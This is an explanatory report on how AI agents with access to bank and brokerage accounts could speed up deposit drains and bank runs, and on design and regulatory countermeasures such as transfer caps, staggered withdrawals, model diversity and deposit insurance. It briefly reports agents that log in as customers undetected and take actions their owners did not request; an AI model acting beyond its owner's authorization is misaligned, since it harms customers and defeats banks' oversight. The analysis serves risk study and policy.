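A few companies let AI agents trade or make payments for customers. Robinhood, a US brokerage, launched agentic trading in May 2026, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026). The agent's money sits in a separate account, and the customer can set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent." An agent that sells shares can push their price down, but another investor buys them, so no bank has to find cash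 to pay the seller. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card payments, which spend a customer's money but don't move savings to another bank.

| Software | What it decides | Who sends the money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or app that can only view accounts | Which account or investment looks best | The customer | Common |
| Trading algorithm or treasury rule | When and how to carry out a person's rule | The software | Long established |
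| Agent with its own account | What to trade, within the customer's limits | The software | On sale from Robinhood |
| Agent with the customer's password | Anything its instructions and the bank's systems allow | The software | In use, against most banks' rules |

### Agents that log in as the customer

Banks worry most about the last row of the table. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that major US banks had detected outside agents in customer accounts. She told CBS News that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026). Her sources also described agents that contacted call centers or appeared to take actions their owners had not requested.

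Morgan Stanley has begun to block these agents, according to Mills's sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not send a payment. These restrictions may change. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

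A bank can block an agent only if it recognizes one. An agent that uses a customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer to the bank. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told a conference in June that he had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that Truist's systems would notice that the activity wasn't his, American Banker reported.

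At the same event, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant listed what a bank would need to confirm: the customer's identity, the agent's identity, the agent's permission to act, and whether the customer intended what the agent did. A password check confirms only the customer's identity, and is unreliable if she has shared the password. Payment records don't show her intent either. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) noted that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

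A bank would have the same blind spot during a run. If money left a thousand accounts within an hour, the bank could not tell whether a thousand people had lost confidence or one popular model had misread a headline. A public statement from its chief executive might calm the people, but it would stop the agents only if they read it and gave it weight.

Nobody has published a count of these agents. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms."

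### Barr's warning and the Fed's survey

Michael Barr said in a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026, that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). The banks could not verify that customers had authorized the agents or that the agents' actions matched their instructions.

He also said that in a crisis, an authorized agent could detect a difference in interest rates or a sign of strain at a bank and immediately move its owner's deposits. A run could then unfold in minutes and overwhelm both the bank's cash management and any attempt by regulators to intervene, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, 2026).

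The attempts in retail accounts described in the speech have happened, although Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that Barr was passing on banks' reports and gave no number of affected accounts. The attempts also don't show that any transfer was completed. Barr and Mills may have heard from some of the same banks, so their evidence isn't necessarily independent. The run in minutes is a scenario that no bank has experienced. Large depositors could already wire money within minutes in 1984, and in Danielsson and Uthemann's model extra speed matters only to the extent that people now fail to withdraw in time.

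Barr also said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt whole markets. But he added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, EconoTimes reported. In June, Breeden had similarly said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, citing a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. She warned that this could change quickly and suggested ways to contain faulty agents if it did.

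Research tools can still make traders behave more alike, because people may act on the same AI-written analysis. But they would act at human speed, and some would disagree with the analysis. The experiments in which LLM agents moved market prices therefore resemble a possible future market more than the present one.

Three days before Barr's speech, the Federal Reserve published a Financial Stability Report in which 87% of surveyed contacts named AI as a salient risk. They cited cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings could pull down the whole stock market, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Reuters lists faster bank runs among the concerns that Barr added. The 87% figure therefore reflects concern about AI in general, not the share of contacts who expect agents to cause runs.

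A cyberattack could lead to a bank run. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* describes how a wave of account takeovers or false balances could make customers doubt whether their money is safe. A person might call the bank or wait for confirmation, but an agent or treasury program instructed to respond to risk alerts might move the money at once.

### Slok's "agentic bank run"

In the most widely discussed forecast of 2026, people's money moves because of interest rates rather than fear. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued on September 27 that assistants such as Muse, which Meta had launched earlier that month, could soon move household cash into accounts that pay far more than an ordinary checking account. If every household did this, he wrote, banks could lose much of the cheap funding behind their loans.

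The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), reported that Slok named several places the money could go, including SoFi, which paid 4.5%. It also quoted Ebrahim Poonawala, a Bank of America analyst, on why agents might succeed where earlier comparison tools had failed. A chatbot can only tell a customer that she earns too little interest, whereas an agent can find the idle cash, compare rates and make the transfer.

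Investors took the threat seriously. The newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026) reports in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money* that shares in JPMorgan and Wells Fargo each fell more than 3% in one day in the week before Slok's note, as Muse climbed the app charts. He argues that agents threaten banks' profits long before their deposits, because most of the cash would stay in the banking system, with any deposits SoFi gained coming from other banks.

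US banks hold about $19 trillion of deposits, according to *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026), so each rise of 0.1 percentage points in the average rate they pay would cost them $19 billion a year. Mukherjee, a Bloomberg columnist, also cites a McKinsey estimate that agents put $65 billion of banks' net interest income on deposits at risk worldwide.

None of this is a run in the strict sense, because a bank can stop these withdrawals by paying more interest. Higher interest does little to keep a depositor who fears for her savings. On a balance of $10,000, an extra four percentage points a year is worth about $8 over a week, while a 5% chance of losing a fifth of the balance in that week costs her $100 on average.

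The same software could take part in either a drain or a run. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) anticipated AI tools that would move deposits according to customers' criteria, such as interest, perceived safety and diversification. An agent that looks for interest contributes to a drain, while one that watches for signs of danger could contribute to a run. Representative Bill Foster, a senior Democrat on banking policy, described the second case to Banking Dive in June 2026, with everyone's agent under standing orders to withdraw "if you even hear a rumor that my bank is in trouble."

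An agent that spread a company's deposits across banks would make runs less likely. If it split $1 million equally among four banks, each balance would be within the $250,000 insurance limit, and the company would have no reason to join a run on any of them.

### How a drain can bring a run closer

Withdrawals by insured depositors can leave a bank exposed to a run by its uninsured depositors, even if none of the uninsured have withdrawn anything. The simplified bank in the discussion of 2023, for example, holds bonds that will repay $100 but would sell for only $88 today, and it owes depositors $90, on which it pays no interest. It can survive withdrawals of up to about $73.

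Suppose $50 of the bank's deposits are uninsured. If all the uninsured depositors withdrew their money, the bank could still pay everyone, so they have no reason to run. Now agents move $30 of insured household money to accounts with better rates, and the bank sells bonds to pay them. The remaining bonds will repay about $66, which is more than the $60 of deposits left. But the bank can now survive only $43 of further withdrawals, so it would fail if the uninsured depositors withdrew their $50.

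The bank could instead pay the households 4% a year to stay. If the bonds mature in three years, this costs $3.60 and lowers the withdrawals the bank can survive to about $47, which is also less than $50. Either way, a run by its uninsured depositors could now make the bank fail, which it couldn't before.

| | Withdrawals the bank can survive | Uninsured deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drain | $73 | $50 |
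| Households leave and the bank sells bonds | $43 | $50 |
| Households stay for 4% a year | $47 | $50 |

The example assumes that the bank earns nothing else and cannot raise new capital. A slow drain would give a real bank time to raise capital, cut costs or make new loans at higher rates. Banks holding mostly old low-rate bonds would suffer most, while a bank that attracted the money could buy new bonds with better yields. But the banks hit hardest would be those already closest to a run.

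### Why household agents may not start a run soon

Four days after Slok's note, Crosman reported in American Banker that experts thought technical hurdles and depositor inertia would keep Muse or any other agent from emptying consumers' bank accounts any time soon.

An agent that wants to move cash to a better account has to open that account, pass an identity check, link it to the old one, log in to the old bank and often enter a code sent to the customer's phone. Any of these steps can require the customer to act, and the old bank may block the agent altogether. However, according to the IMF paper, identity rules may not prevent an AI tool from opening accounts once the customer has uploaded her documents and authorized it to act for her.

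Inertia is a strong argument because millions of savers could already earn far more by switching accounts and have not done so. They would also have to trust an agent with their savings. But a customer only has to set up an agent once, and her inertia then leaves it running, because it keeps acting until she stops it. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, also in American Banker, thought that Slok might be slightly premature.

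Both arguments concern the drain. The sceptics have a better argument against a panic. Most households have balances within the insurance limit, and those households largely left their money where it was in 2023. An agent that understood deposit insurance would have no more reason to move the money than they had.

But an agent with a standing order like Foster's, to leave at any rumor, might withdraw even if insurance covered the whole balance. Whether agents take insurance into account depends on their instructions and training. The run games with LLMs did not test this, because none of their main versions offered insurance.

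Transfer limits would slow even an agent that ignored deposit insurance. Suppose 10,000 customers each have $20,000 in a bank that lets them send $5,000 a day online. If all their agents try to withdraw everything at once, $50 million of the $200 million can leave on the first day, and the bank has three more days to raise the rest. It would take 2,320 transfers of $5,000 to match the average withdrawal in the run on Signature.

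### Company cash and the missing figures

These protections are much weaker for companies because their balances often exceed the insurance limit and they need to make large payments. Companies already let their treasury software make payments over direct links to banks, within set permissions and with a record of what it does, as Ward told the conference in June. So far this software mostly follows fixed rules, but a company could give the same authority to an agent without building new connections.

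Mukherjee thinks treasury software firms such as Kyriba and GTreasury, or larger ones such as SAP and Oracle, could do this for their clients and would then decide where the money goes. A few software firms would then be in a similar position to SVB's venture capital investors, except that they could make the transfers as well as recommend them.

The size of the danger depends on how much uninsured money agents can move by themselves:

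agents' share = uninsured deposits that agents can transfer without approval / all uninsured deposits

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of uninsured deposits. Agents can view accounts that hold $3 billion of these deposits, but can send payments without approval only from accounts that hold $1 billion. They can therefore move 25% of the deposits without approval. If payment limits let them send no more than $200 million a day, they can move at most 5% on the first day.

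The share of agent-held deposits that would be dangerous depends on the bank. In the earlier example with θ = 0.6, agents that all made the same mistake could bring down the bank only if they held about 52% of its deposits. At θ = 0.55, about 35% would be enough, because more of the human depositors would already be leaving. A supervisor would also need to know which model each agent uses, since agents built on different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

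Nobody appears to publish the share of deposits that AI agents can move. Larger US banks report their total uninsured deposits every quarter, but not who or what can move them. The Fedwire records that revealed the runs of 2023 don't show whether a person or a program ordered a payment. Robinhood can count the agents in its own accounts, and the makers of assistants may know how many users have connected a bank account, but a bank can't count agents that log in as its customers. Corporate treasury systems probably hold the most useful data, because they log what each program has permission to do and cover the kind of large company accounts that emptied fastest in 2023.

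## Countermeasures in the design of the agents

Few AI agents can yet empty a bank account by themselves, so developers, advisers and banks still have time to change how agents would behave in a panic. They could use different models, supply different data, slow the agents down, limit the money they can move, or change their goals. The most detailed test of such changes is a simulation of stock portfolios.

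### A simulated market of AI advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market of 20 large US stocks in which about 3,000 AI advisers each manage a client's portfolio. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not LLMs, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on what Ross and colleagues had measured among real models. The stocks' underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. In the baseline, the advisers hold 5% of the market, and about 80% of them use one vendor's model, which matches the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026.

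Each adviser forms a view of every stock and shifts money towards the ones it favors. It updates these choices when its client opens a chat, which happens more often after large market moves. It also checks the portfolio's risk every day. Half of the advisers have a volatility target, which makes them sell shares when prices swing more widely. Thirty percent have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's shareholding once the portfolio is 15% below its peak. The advisers trade immediately, and their net selling pushes prices down.

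Kohli measures harm as the five-day fall in the stock index caused by the advisers' own trading, at a level that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. This fall was 1.4% when advisers held 5% of the market and 2.2% when they held 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

He also replayed past crises with AI advisers holding 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40% without them, by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they made the final low 1.5 percentage points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

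Kohli then changed the advisers' design. The table shows how this affected the worst-case fall and clients' risk-adjusted returns. The figures in brackets are 95% margins of error.

| Change | Worst-case fall caused by advisers | Clients' risk-adjusted return, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular vendors | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Client-specific share of views raised from 40% to 80% | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
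| Heavy random noise added to each view | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36% (±10) | +0.54 (±0.53) |
| Different risk settings for each adviser | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Daily cap on advisers' trading after heavy flows | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| 5-day trades, different settings and cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |
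| The same three, plus ten vendors and more client-specific views | −62% (±8) | +0.49 (±1.11) |

Adding vendors made no difference because an adviser's views mostly move money between stocks. The whole market falls when risk rules cause many advisers to reduce their shareholdings at once, and those rules don't depend on the vendor. Random noise made the advisers trade about eleven times the value of their portfolios each year, compared with about once in the baseline, and clients paid the trading costs.

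The best remedy depends on which rule the advisers follow. When they all had a volatility target, giving them different settings reduced the worst-case fall by 65%, and slowing their trading reduced it by 19%. When they all had a drawdown rule, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect. According to Kohli, this is because all advisers see the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, whereas clients with different portfolios already reach their loss limits at different times.

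The cap requires platforms to pool their trading totals. A very loose cap reduced the worst-case fall by 27% and a very tight one by 59%, but the tight one restricted trading on more than half of all days. Combined with slower trades and varied settings, the medium cap applied on only 0.7% of days. Platforms could add random noise to the totals to protect clients' privacy. With ten million clients, this noise didn't weaken the cap.

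### The fragility index

Kohli also built an index to give advance warning of such falls:

fragility index = 10,000 × Yσ√q / (1 − κ)

Y measures how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the standard deviation of the advisers' net daily trading, as a share of market volume. κ measures how much more selling a price fall triggers. If Y = 1, σ = 1.2%, q = 0.04 and κ = 0, the index is 24. If q rises to 0.16, the index doubles to 48.

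To calibrate the index, Kohli simulated 240 markets with random settings for five years each. He calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to forecast the worst-case fall in the second. After fitting the relationship on 160 markets, he tested it on the other 80, where the index explained 56% of the variation. The advisers' market share explained 23%, the correlation between their views explained 12%, and vendor concentration explained none. The average error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared with a median fall of 0.87.

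Leaving out κ made no difference to the forecasts, so the index mainly reflects how much the advisers trade in the same direction and how easily their trades move prices. The conversion into an expected loss also depends on the simulation's price formula, and Kohli says it will need re-estimating once real data on agents' trading exist.

These results don't carry over directly to bank runs. In Kohli's simulation, no adviser sells out of fear that others will sell first, so it describes a fire sale caused by common rules. A run on one bank resembles a rush out of one stock more than a fall in the whole market, since depositors usually move their money to another bank. For single stocks, the combination of slower trades, varied settings and a cap reduced extreme moves by a third. Kohli concludes that model diversity helps against crowding in single stocks, but his figures provide little support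 for this, because having ten equal vendors had no clear effect on extreme single-stock moves.

### Using several base models

Spreading savers across vendors attacks the premise that agents decide alike. The gain depends on how often the vendors' models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The effective number of independent forecasters is therefore

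3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

Suppose a bank's depositors use three models, with a third of deposits depending on each. The bank has a strength of θ = 0.6, and each model has a 16% chance of producing a mistaken recommendation to withdraw. The bank fails if at least two models make this mistake.

| Models behind the deposits | Chance that the sound bank fails |
|---|---|
| One model | 16% |
| Three models, error correlation 0.77 | 14% |
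| Three models, error correlation 0.40 | 11% |
| Three independent models | 7% |

Begin and colleagues measured the 0.40 between small models from different developers. The 0.77 may overstate the problem, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

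Mixed groups can also be unpredictable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes simulated markets in which six different LLMs traded with each other. Their shared error made up 41% of the average squared error, so the six models were equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. The same mixture produced a stable market in some runs and a price bubble in others.

A developer who wants variety should measure how often models err together, because the vendor's name is a poor guide to which models make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a model from another family, Gemma, than those of a smaller Qwen model. Retraining the same model also adds little variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a second copy of a model, trained from a different random starting point, added only 0.11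 to the effective number of judges on a panel.

Vendor diversity helps most when something goes wrong at a single vendor. Kohli gave advisers falsely pessimistic information for five days. When it reached only the vendor with 80% of the advisers, the index fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal vendors. When it reached every vendor, the index fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% whether one vendor dominated or all ten were equal. These results partly support Nagaraj and Lee's proposal to limit the financial system's dependence on any one model. Such limits would contain the damage from a faulty model, but they would do little about a false headline that misleads every model.

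Using two equally accurate models that make different mistakes leaves the customer no worse off, but a weaker model chosen for variety gives her worse advice every day in return for protection against a rare event.

### Different information for different clients

Designers can give agents different information so that they rely less on common signals. This matters even when the agents use models from many vendors. Ross and colleagues show mathematically that mixing models removes the part of the shared error that comes from each model's training, but leaves the part that comes from a common environment, such as the same news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites evidence that models copy analyst ratings included in their prompts, so one mistaken rating could mislead agents built on every major model.

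The run model with a public signal had several possible equilibria when public precision was 36 and private precision was 100. If better private information for each depositor's agent raised private precision above about 206, only one equilibrium would remain. LLM investors in the *Ex Machina* experiment behaved much as the theory predicts when each received a private signal. But households rarely know anything private about their bank's loans, and buying independent research for each client would be expensive.

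An agent can learn about its client more easily than about the bank. If it knows that insurance covers her whole balance, or that she won't need the money for a year, it has less reason to react to a headline. This information changes the agent's estimate of what she stands to lose, not its estimate of the bank's strength. She has to give up some privacy to provide it, and nobody has tested whether giving agents this information would stop a run.

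### Spreading withdrawals over time

A run depends on agents moving enough money fast enough to matter, and staggered withdrawals slow them down. Suppose agents hold all the deposits at a bank with θ = 0.6, and a false report persuades all of them to leave. If each picks a random time over the next five days, only a fifth of the money leaves on the first day. If someone corrects the report that evening and the remaining agents check again, the bank survives, but without a correction it fails on the fourth day.

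Randomness makes withdrawals less synchronized, but it doesn't remove the reason to withdraw. An agent scheduled for day five can work out that the bank will fail on day four, so it would do better to withdraw at once. So would every other agent with a late slot, and the schedule will break down unless software enforces it. In Fu and colleagues' debt game, loans came due in waves, but the borrower still failed in 83% of trials.

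An enforced delay makes runs less likely, but at the clients' expense. In the earlier example from Danielsson and Uthemann's model, the run threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.30 if only 60% of those who try to leave get out in time. Banks with a strength between 0.30 and 0.50 now survive, but when a weaker bank fails, 40% of the clients who tried to leave lose money they could have saved.

### Limits on what an agent may move

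A cap on how much an agent can transfer without fresh consent targets the same premise and is easier to explain to a customer. Like the daily transfer limits in the earlier example, it would give the bank more time to raise cash.

Officials have proposed similar limits. Barr called for technical controls on what agents can do and explicit consent to specific actions, 信報財經新聞 reported. *The Mills Review* (Sheldon Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), distinguishes AI that prepares actions for a person to approve from AI that acts continuously within agreed limits. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review says customers should be able to grant authority that is "bounded, revocable, verifiable".

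Asking customers to approve withdrawals works less well in a panic. If thousands of customers receive a message at once asking whether their agent may move their money out of the same bank, the message itself becomes a public signal that the bank is in trouble. Many would probably approve, and some would withdraw more than the agent had proposed. Requiring approval for everything would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported that Breeden doubted firms could rely on a person to check every action.

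A limit works best outside the AI model, in software that the model can't override. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none could halt trading without waiting for the LLM to respond. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a position or loss limit outside the model. When Wang and Saxena added automatic halts and hard loss limits to their simulated market, a fake headline no longer caused crashes. However, a loss limit that forces a sale could synchronize agents in the same way as Kohli's drawdown rules.

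Nagaraj and Lee give a theoretical reason to set limits in advance. They prove that if no review can stop a harmful action in time, only prevention works against irreversible harm. A completed wire transfer is hard to reverse, so a bank has to stop it before the money leaves.

Caps would barely affect most households, since they rarely move their whole balance in a day. Companies need to make large payments to staff and regular suppliers, so a bank could cap only a company's transfers to its own accounts at other banks.

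### Objectives that count the cost to others

Developers could also instruct agents to consider the harm that a withdrawal does to other depositors, which could make similar agents less likely to tip towards leaving a bank that could survive. In the ten-person bank, a depositor who leaves forces the bank to sell another loan cheaply, and the other depositors bear most of the loss. The last column shows how much weight an agent would have to give each dollar that others lose before it preferred to stay.

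| Others who withdraw | Client gains by leaving | Others lose | Weight needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4 | $64 | 6% |
| 6 | $20 | $80 | 25% |
| 7 | $47 | $107 | 44% |
| 8 | $89 | $89 | 100% |

If every agent valued a dollar of other people's losses at 30 cents, each would stay until seven others had left, instead of five. A modest concern for others could therefore stop a small panic from growing. It would not stop a run once the bank was sure to fail, because leaving then only takes money from other people in the queue.

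Neither *Ex Machina* nor FRAIL gave agents such an objective, so nobody knows whether LLMs would apply it consistently. The agent's restraint also costs its own client $20 when six others leave.

### Why a client might refuse

Suppose a company has $1 million of uninsured cash in a bank, and its agent estimates a 5% chance that the bank will fail and cost the company a fifth of that money. Waiting costs the company $10,000 on average, while a wire transfer costs very little. A company too small to affect the bank's survival would therefore prefer an agent that withdraws the money, even if all the companies would be better off with agents that waited.

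Competition makes this worse, because a platform that slows its agents down could lose customers to one that promises to get them out first. Ross and colleagues describe a similar problem when firms choose models. Each firm wants the most capable one, although the market would be safer if firms used a wider variety. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis of cyberattacks, firms spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others.

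Kohli applied each change to all the simulated advisers at once, so his finding that clients lost nothing on average doesn't show what would happen to a client whose adviser sold slowly while others sold immediately.

Restraint may also conflict with an adviser's legal duties. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm would find it hard to defend an agent that knowingly left a customer's savings in a failing bank for the sake of other depositors. Kohli acknowledges a conflict between what suits each client and what keeps the market stable. His varied risk settings reduce this conflict because every client still has a risk limit, though some will sell later than others.

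Insured customers risk little if their agents don't join a run, because the worst they face is losing access to their money for a few days. A developer could therefore tell agents never to move a fully insured balance just because the bank might fail. Agents may need this instruction, since about a third of the insured LLM depositors in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation withdrew. But large uninsured depositors drove the runs of 2023, and the instruction would not cover them.

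Uninsured depositors need a different reason to stay, and binding commitments can provide one. In the ten-person bank, two people need their cash and eight can wait. If five of the eight lock in their deposits, each of the other three knows that at most four others can leave. Waiting then pays at least $107, compared with $100 for withdrawing, so all three stay. Commitments also made bank failures much rarer in FRAIL.

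A client who commits to keeping her money in a bank can't withdraw it if the bank's loans turn out to be bad. Her adviser could justify this for money she doesn't need soon, at a bank whose finances it has checked, and probably only in return for higher interest. Fixed-term deposits already offer such a bargain. The client accepts the risk in calm times, so her agent doesn't have to choose between her interests and the bank's survival during a panic.

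## Countermeasures in the rules for banks, markets and supervisors

Clients can refuse to use an agent that holds back from withdrawing in a panic, but they can't opt out of a rule that binds every bank or fund. Most of these rules are older than AI agents. They change how much a depositor loses by staying while others leave, so they should influence any agent that weighs its client's losses.

### Wider deposit insurance

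A full guarantee removes the reason to run, but a partial one may not. Suppose the government guarantees $90 of each $100 in the ten-person bank. If the other nine depositors withdraw, the tenth gets $90 by waiting. If she joins the queue, she has an eight-in-ten chance of $100 and otherwise gets $90, or $98 on average, so she joins. Britain's partial guarantee in 2007 covered the first £2,000 of a balance in full and 90% of the next £33,000. Customers of the mortgage lender Northern Rock queued for their money anyway, until the government guaranteed all of it.

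Partial cover still makes runs less likely. In the global game, a depositor at the threshold gives the bank a chance θ\* of surviving. Suppose leaving pays $100, while waiting pays $120 if the bank survives and the guaranteed amount G if it fails. She is indifferent when 120θ\* + G(1 − θ\*) = 100, which gives

θ\* = (100 − G) / (120 − G)

The threshold is 0.83 with no guarantee, 0.50 with a guarantee of $80, 0.33 with $90 and zero with $100. The last $10 of cover therefore lowers the threshold by as much as the first $80.

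In May 2023, after large uninsured depositors had driven the runs on US banks, the FDIC set out three options for deposit insurance: a higher limit, unlimited coverage, or much higher coverage only for the accounts businesses use to pay staff and bills. It favored the third, which would protect the deposits most likely to be withdrawn in a run without insuring every large investor.

The usual objection to deposit insurance is that insured depositors stop caring how their bank invests, so a reckless bank can fund itself as cheaply as a careful one. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries over the period 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. But uninsured depositors don't necessarily provide useful discipline. Those at SVB stayed while its bond losses built up, then tried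 to withdraw almost everything within two days, which was too late to correct the bank's behavior.

Agents could improve how depositors discipline banks, since they can read every bank's accounts each quarter and move money gradually. That is a reason to leave some deposits uninsured. The case is weaker if the agents share a model, because they might then all withdraw money from a sound bank that the model had misread.

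Agents could also bring more deposits under insurance without any change in the law, by splitting a company's cash among many banks. US banks pay premiums on their assets minus tangible equity, not on their insured deposits, so the insurance fund would carry more risk for roughly the same income.

### Central bank lending

A bank that can borrow against its loans doesn't have to sell them at a discount. When five people withdraw from the ten-person bank, it needs $300 more than it has in cash. If it sells loans, each of the five who wait gets $96. If it borrows the $300 at 5% interest instead, it repays $315 at the end of the year and has $645 left. Each of the five then gets $129, which is more than they would get by withdrawing.

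Whether this works can depend on how much the central bank lends against each asset. In the simplified example from 2023, a bank owes depositors $90 and holds bonds that will repay $100 but would sell for $88 today. A loan of $88 against the bonds would leave the bank $2 short if every depositor withdrew, while a loan at face value would cover all deposits. The Federal Reserve's emergency program of March 2023 lent at face value for up to a year. But bonds worth $88 then secure a loan of up to $100, so the public may bear the shortfall if the bank fails. Lending at face value also gives the largest benefit to the banks that took the most interest-rate risk.

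A central bank needs time to check and value loans before it lends against them, and a run that lasts hours leaves no time for this. SVB had pledged little collateral at the Federal Reserve and could not move more there before it failed. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed in 2016 that every bank pledge enough collateral in advance to cover all the money it could lose in a run. If the central bank lent 75 cents for each dollar of loans pledged, the ten-person bank would have $200 in cash and a $600 credit line. It could take only $800 in deposits repayable on demand and would have to raise the other $200 from investors willing to wait for repayment.

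Emergency lending can also frighten depositors. The queues at Northern Rock began after the BBC reported that the Bank of England would lend to it. Banks know this and often put off borrowing until they are desperate. An agent that scans the news all night would find such a report within seconds, and if it knew only that weak banks borrow, it would treat the report as a reason to withdraw money. If banks had already pledged collateral and borrowed small amounts in ordinary weeks, agents could infer much less from a loan.

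### More liquid reserves and more capital

International rules require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. The rules assume, for example, that companies withdraw 40% of the uninsured deposits they don't need for daily business. SVB, which US regulators had exempted from the rules, faced demands for more than 80% of its deposits within two days. In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, proposed an additional test covering five days.

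When supervisors shorten the period over which they assume deposits will leave, a bank needs more cash only if they also assume that more money will leave, or if some of its reserves take days to sell. A bank with enough cash to pay out 40% of its deposits over a month can also pay out that amount in an hour.

Agents that share a model make the assumption harder to choose. In the earlier example, an average of 16% of depositors left a bank of strength 0.6, whether their errors were independent or shared. With independent errors, a reserve slightly above 16% would cover the withdrawals every time. With a fully shared error, either all depositors leave or none do, so the same reserve would be far too small when they leave. Average outflows from calm years would not reveal this difference.

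Reserves also reduce lending. If the ten-person bank held $400 in cash instead of $200, seven other depositors would have to leave, rather than five, before withdrawing paid more than waiting. But the bank would lend a quarter less, and depositors who waited would get $115 instead of $120 in a year without a run.

More capital can prevent runs where reserves are already easy to sell. If shareholders provided $2 more and depositors $2 less in the 2023 example, the bank could repay every depositor by selling at the market price, so no depositor would need to worry about what the others do.

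British rules are moving slightly the other way. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, completed a review that would lower major UK banks' requirement for the main form of capital by about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that much larger cuts could cause banks to "lose market confidence more quickly when losses arise". The committee also found that banks hold more capital than the rules require, partly because of obstacles to using the buffers meant for a crisis. Similarly, banks may hesitate to spend their liquid reserves if they fear falling below the minimum.

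### Notice periods, gates and redemption prices

A bank or fund can also slow withdrawals by requiring notice. An account with 30 days' notice gives the bank a month to find buyers for its loans. But giving notice is usually free, so an agent might constantly give notice at every bank and cancel it whenever it saw no danger. Giving notice would then need to carry a charge, such as lost interest during the notice period.

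A gate temporarily stops all withdrawals. An unexpected gate can protect a sound bank from fire sales, but depositors who expect one have a new reason to withdraw, because being locked in harms them even when the bank's assets are good.

US money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which many companies treat like bank accounts, showed how this happens. From 2016, some of them could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days or charge a fee if liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. Suppose such a fund has 100 investors with $1 each, and $40 of its assets are liquid. It can pay 40 investors without selling anything else. But the fifteenth redemption leaves $25 of liquid assets out of $85, just under 30%, so the fund can suspend withdrawals. An investor who can't go without the money must therefore worry about 15 others leaving instead of 40.

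In March 2020 investors pulled about 30% of the money out of institutional prime money market funds within two weeks. A fund could block withdrawals if its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets, and Lei Li and colleagues found that withdrawals were heavier at funds closer to that threshold. US regulators abolished this type of gate in 2023. An AI agent can read every prospectus and track each fund's published liquidity daily, so it would probably react to such a threshold sooner and more consistently than a person, who might have to look up the rule.

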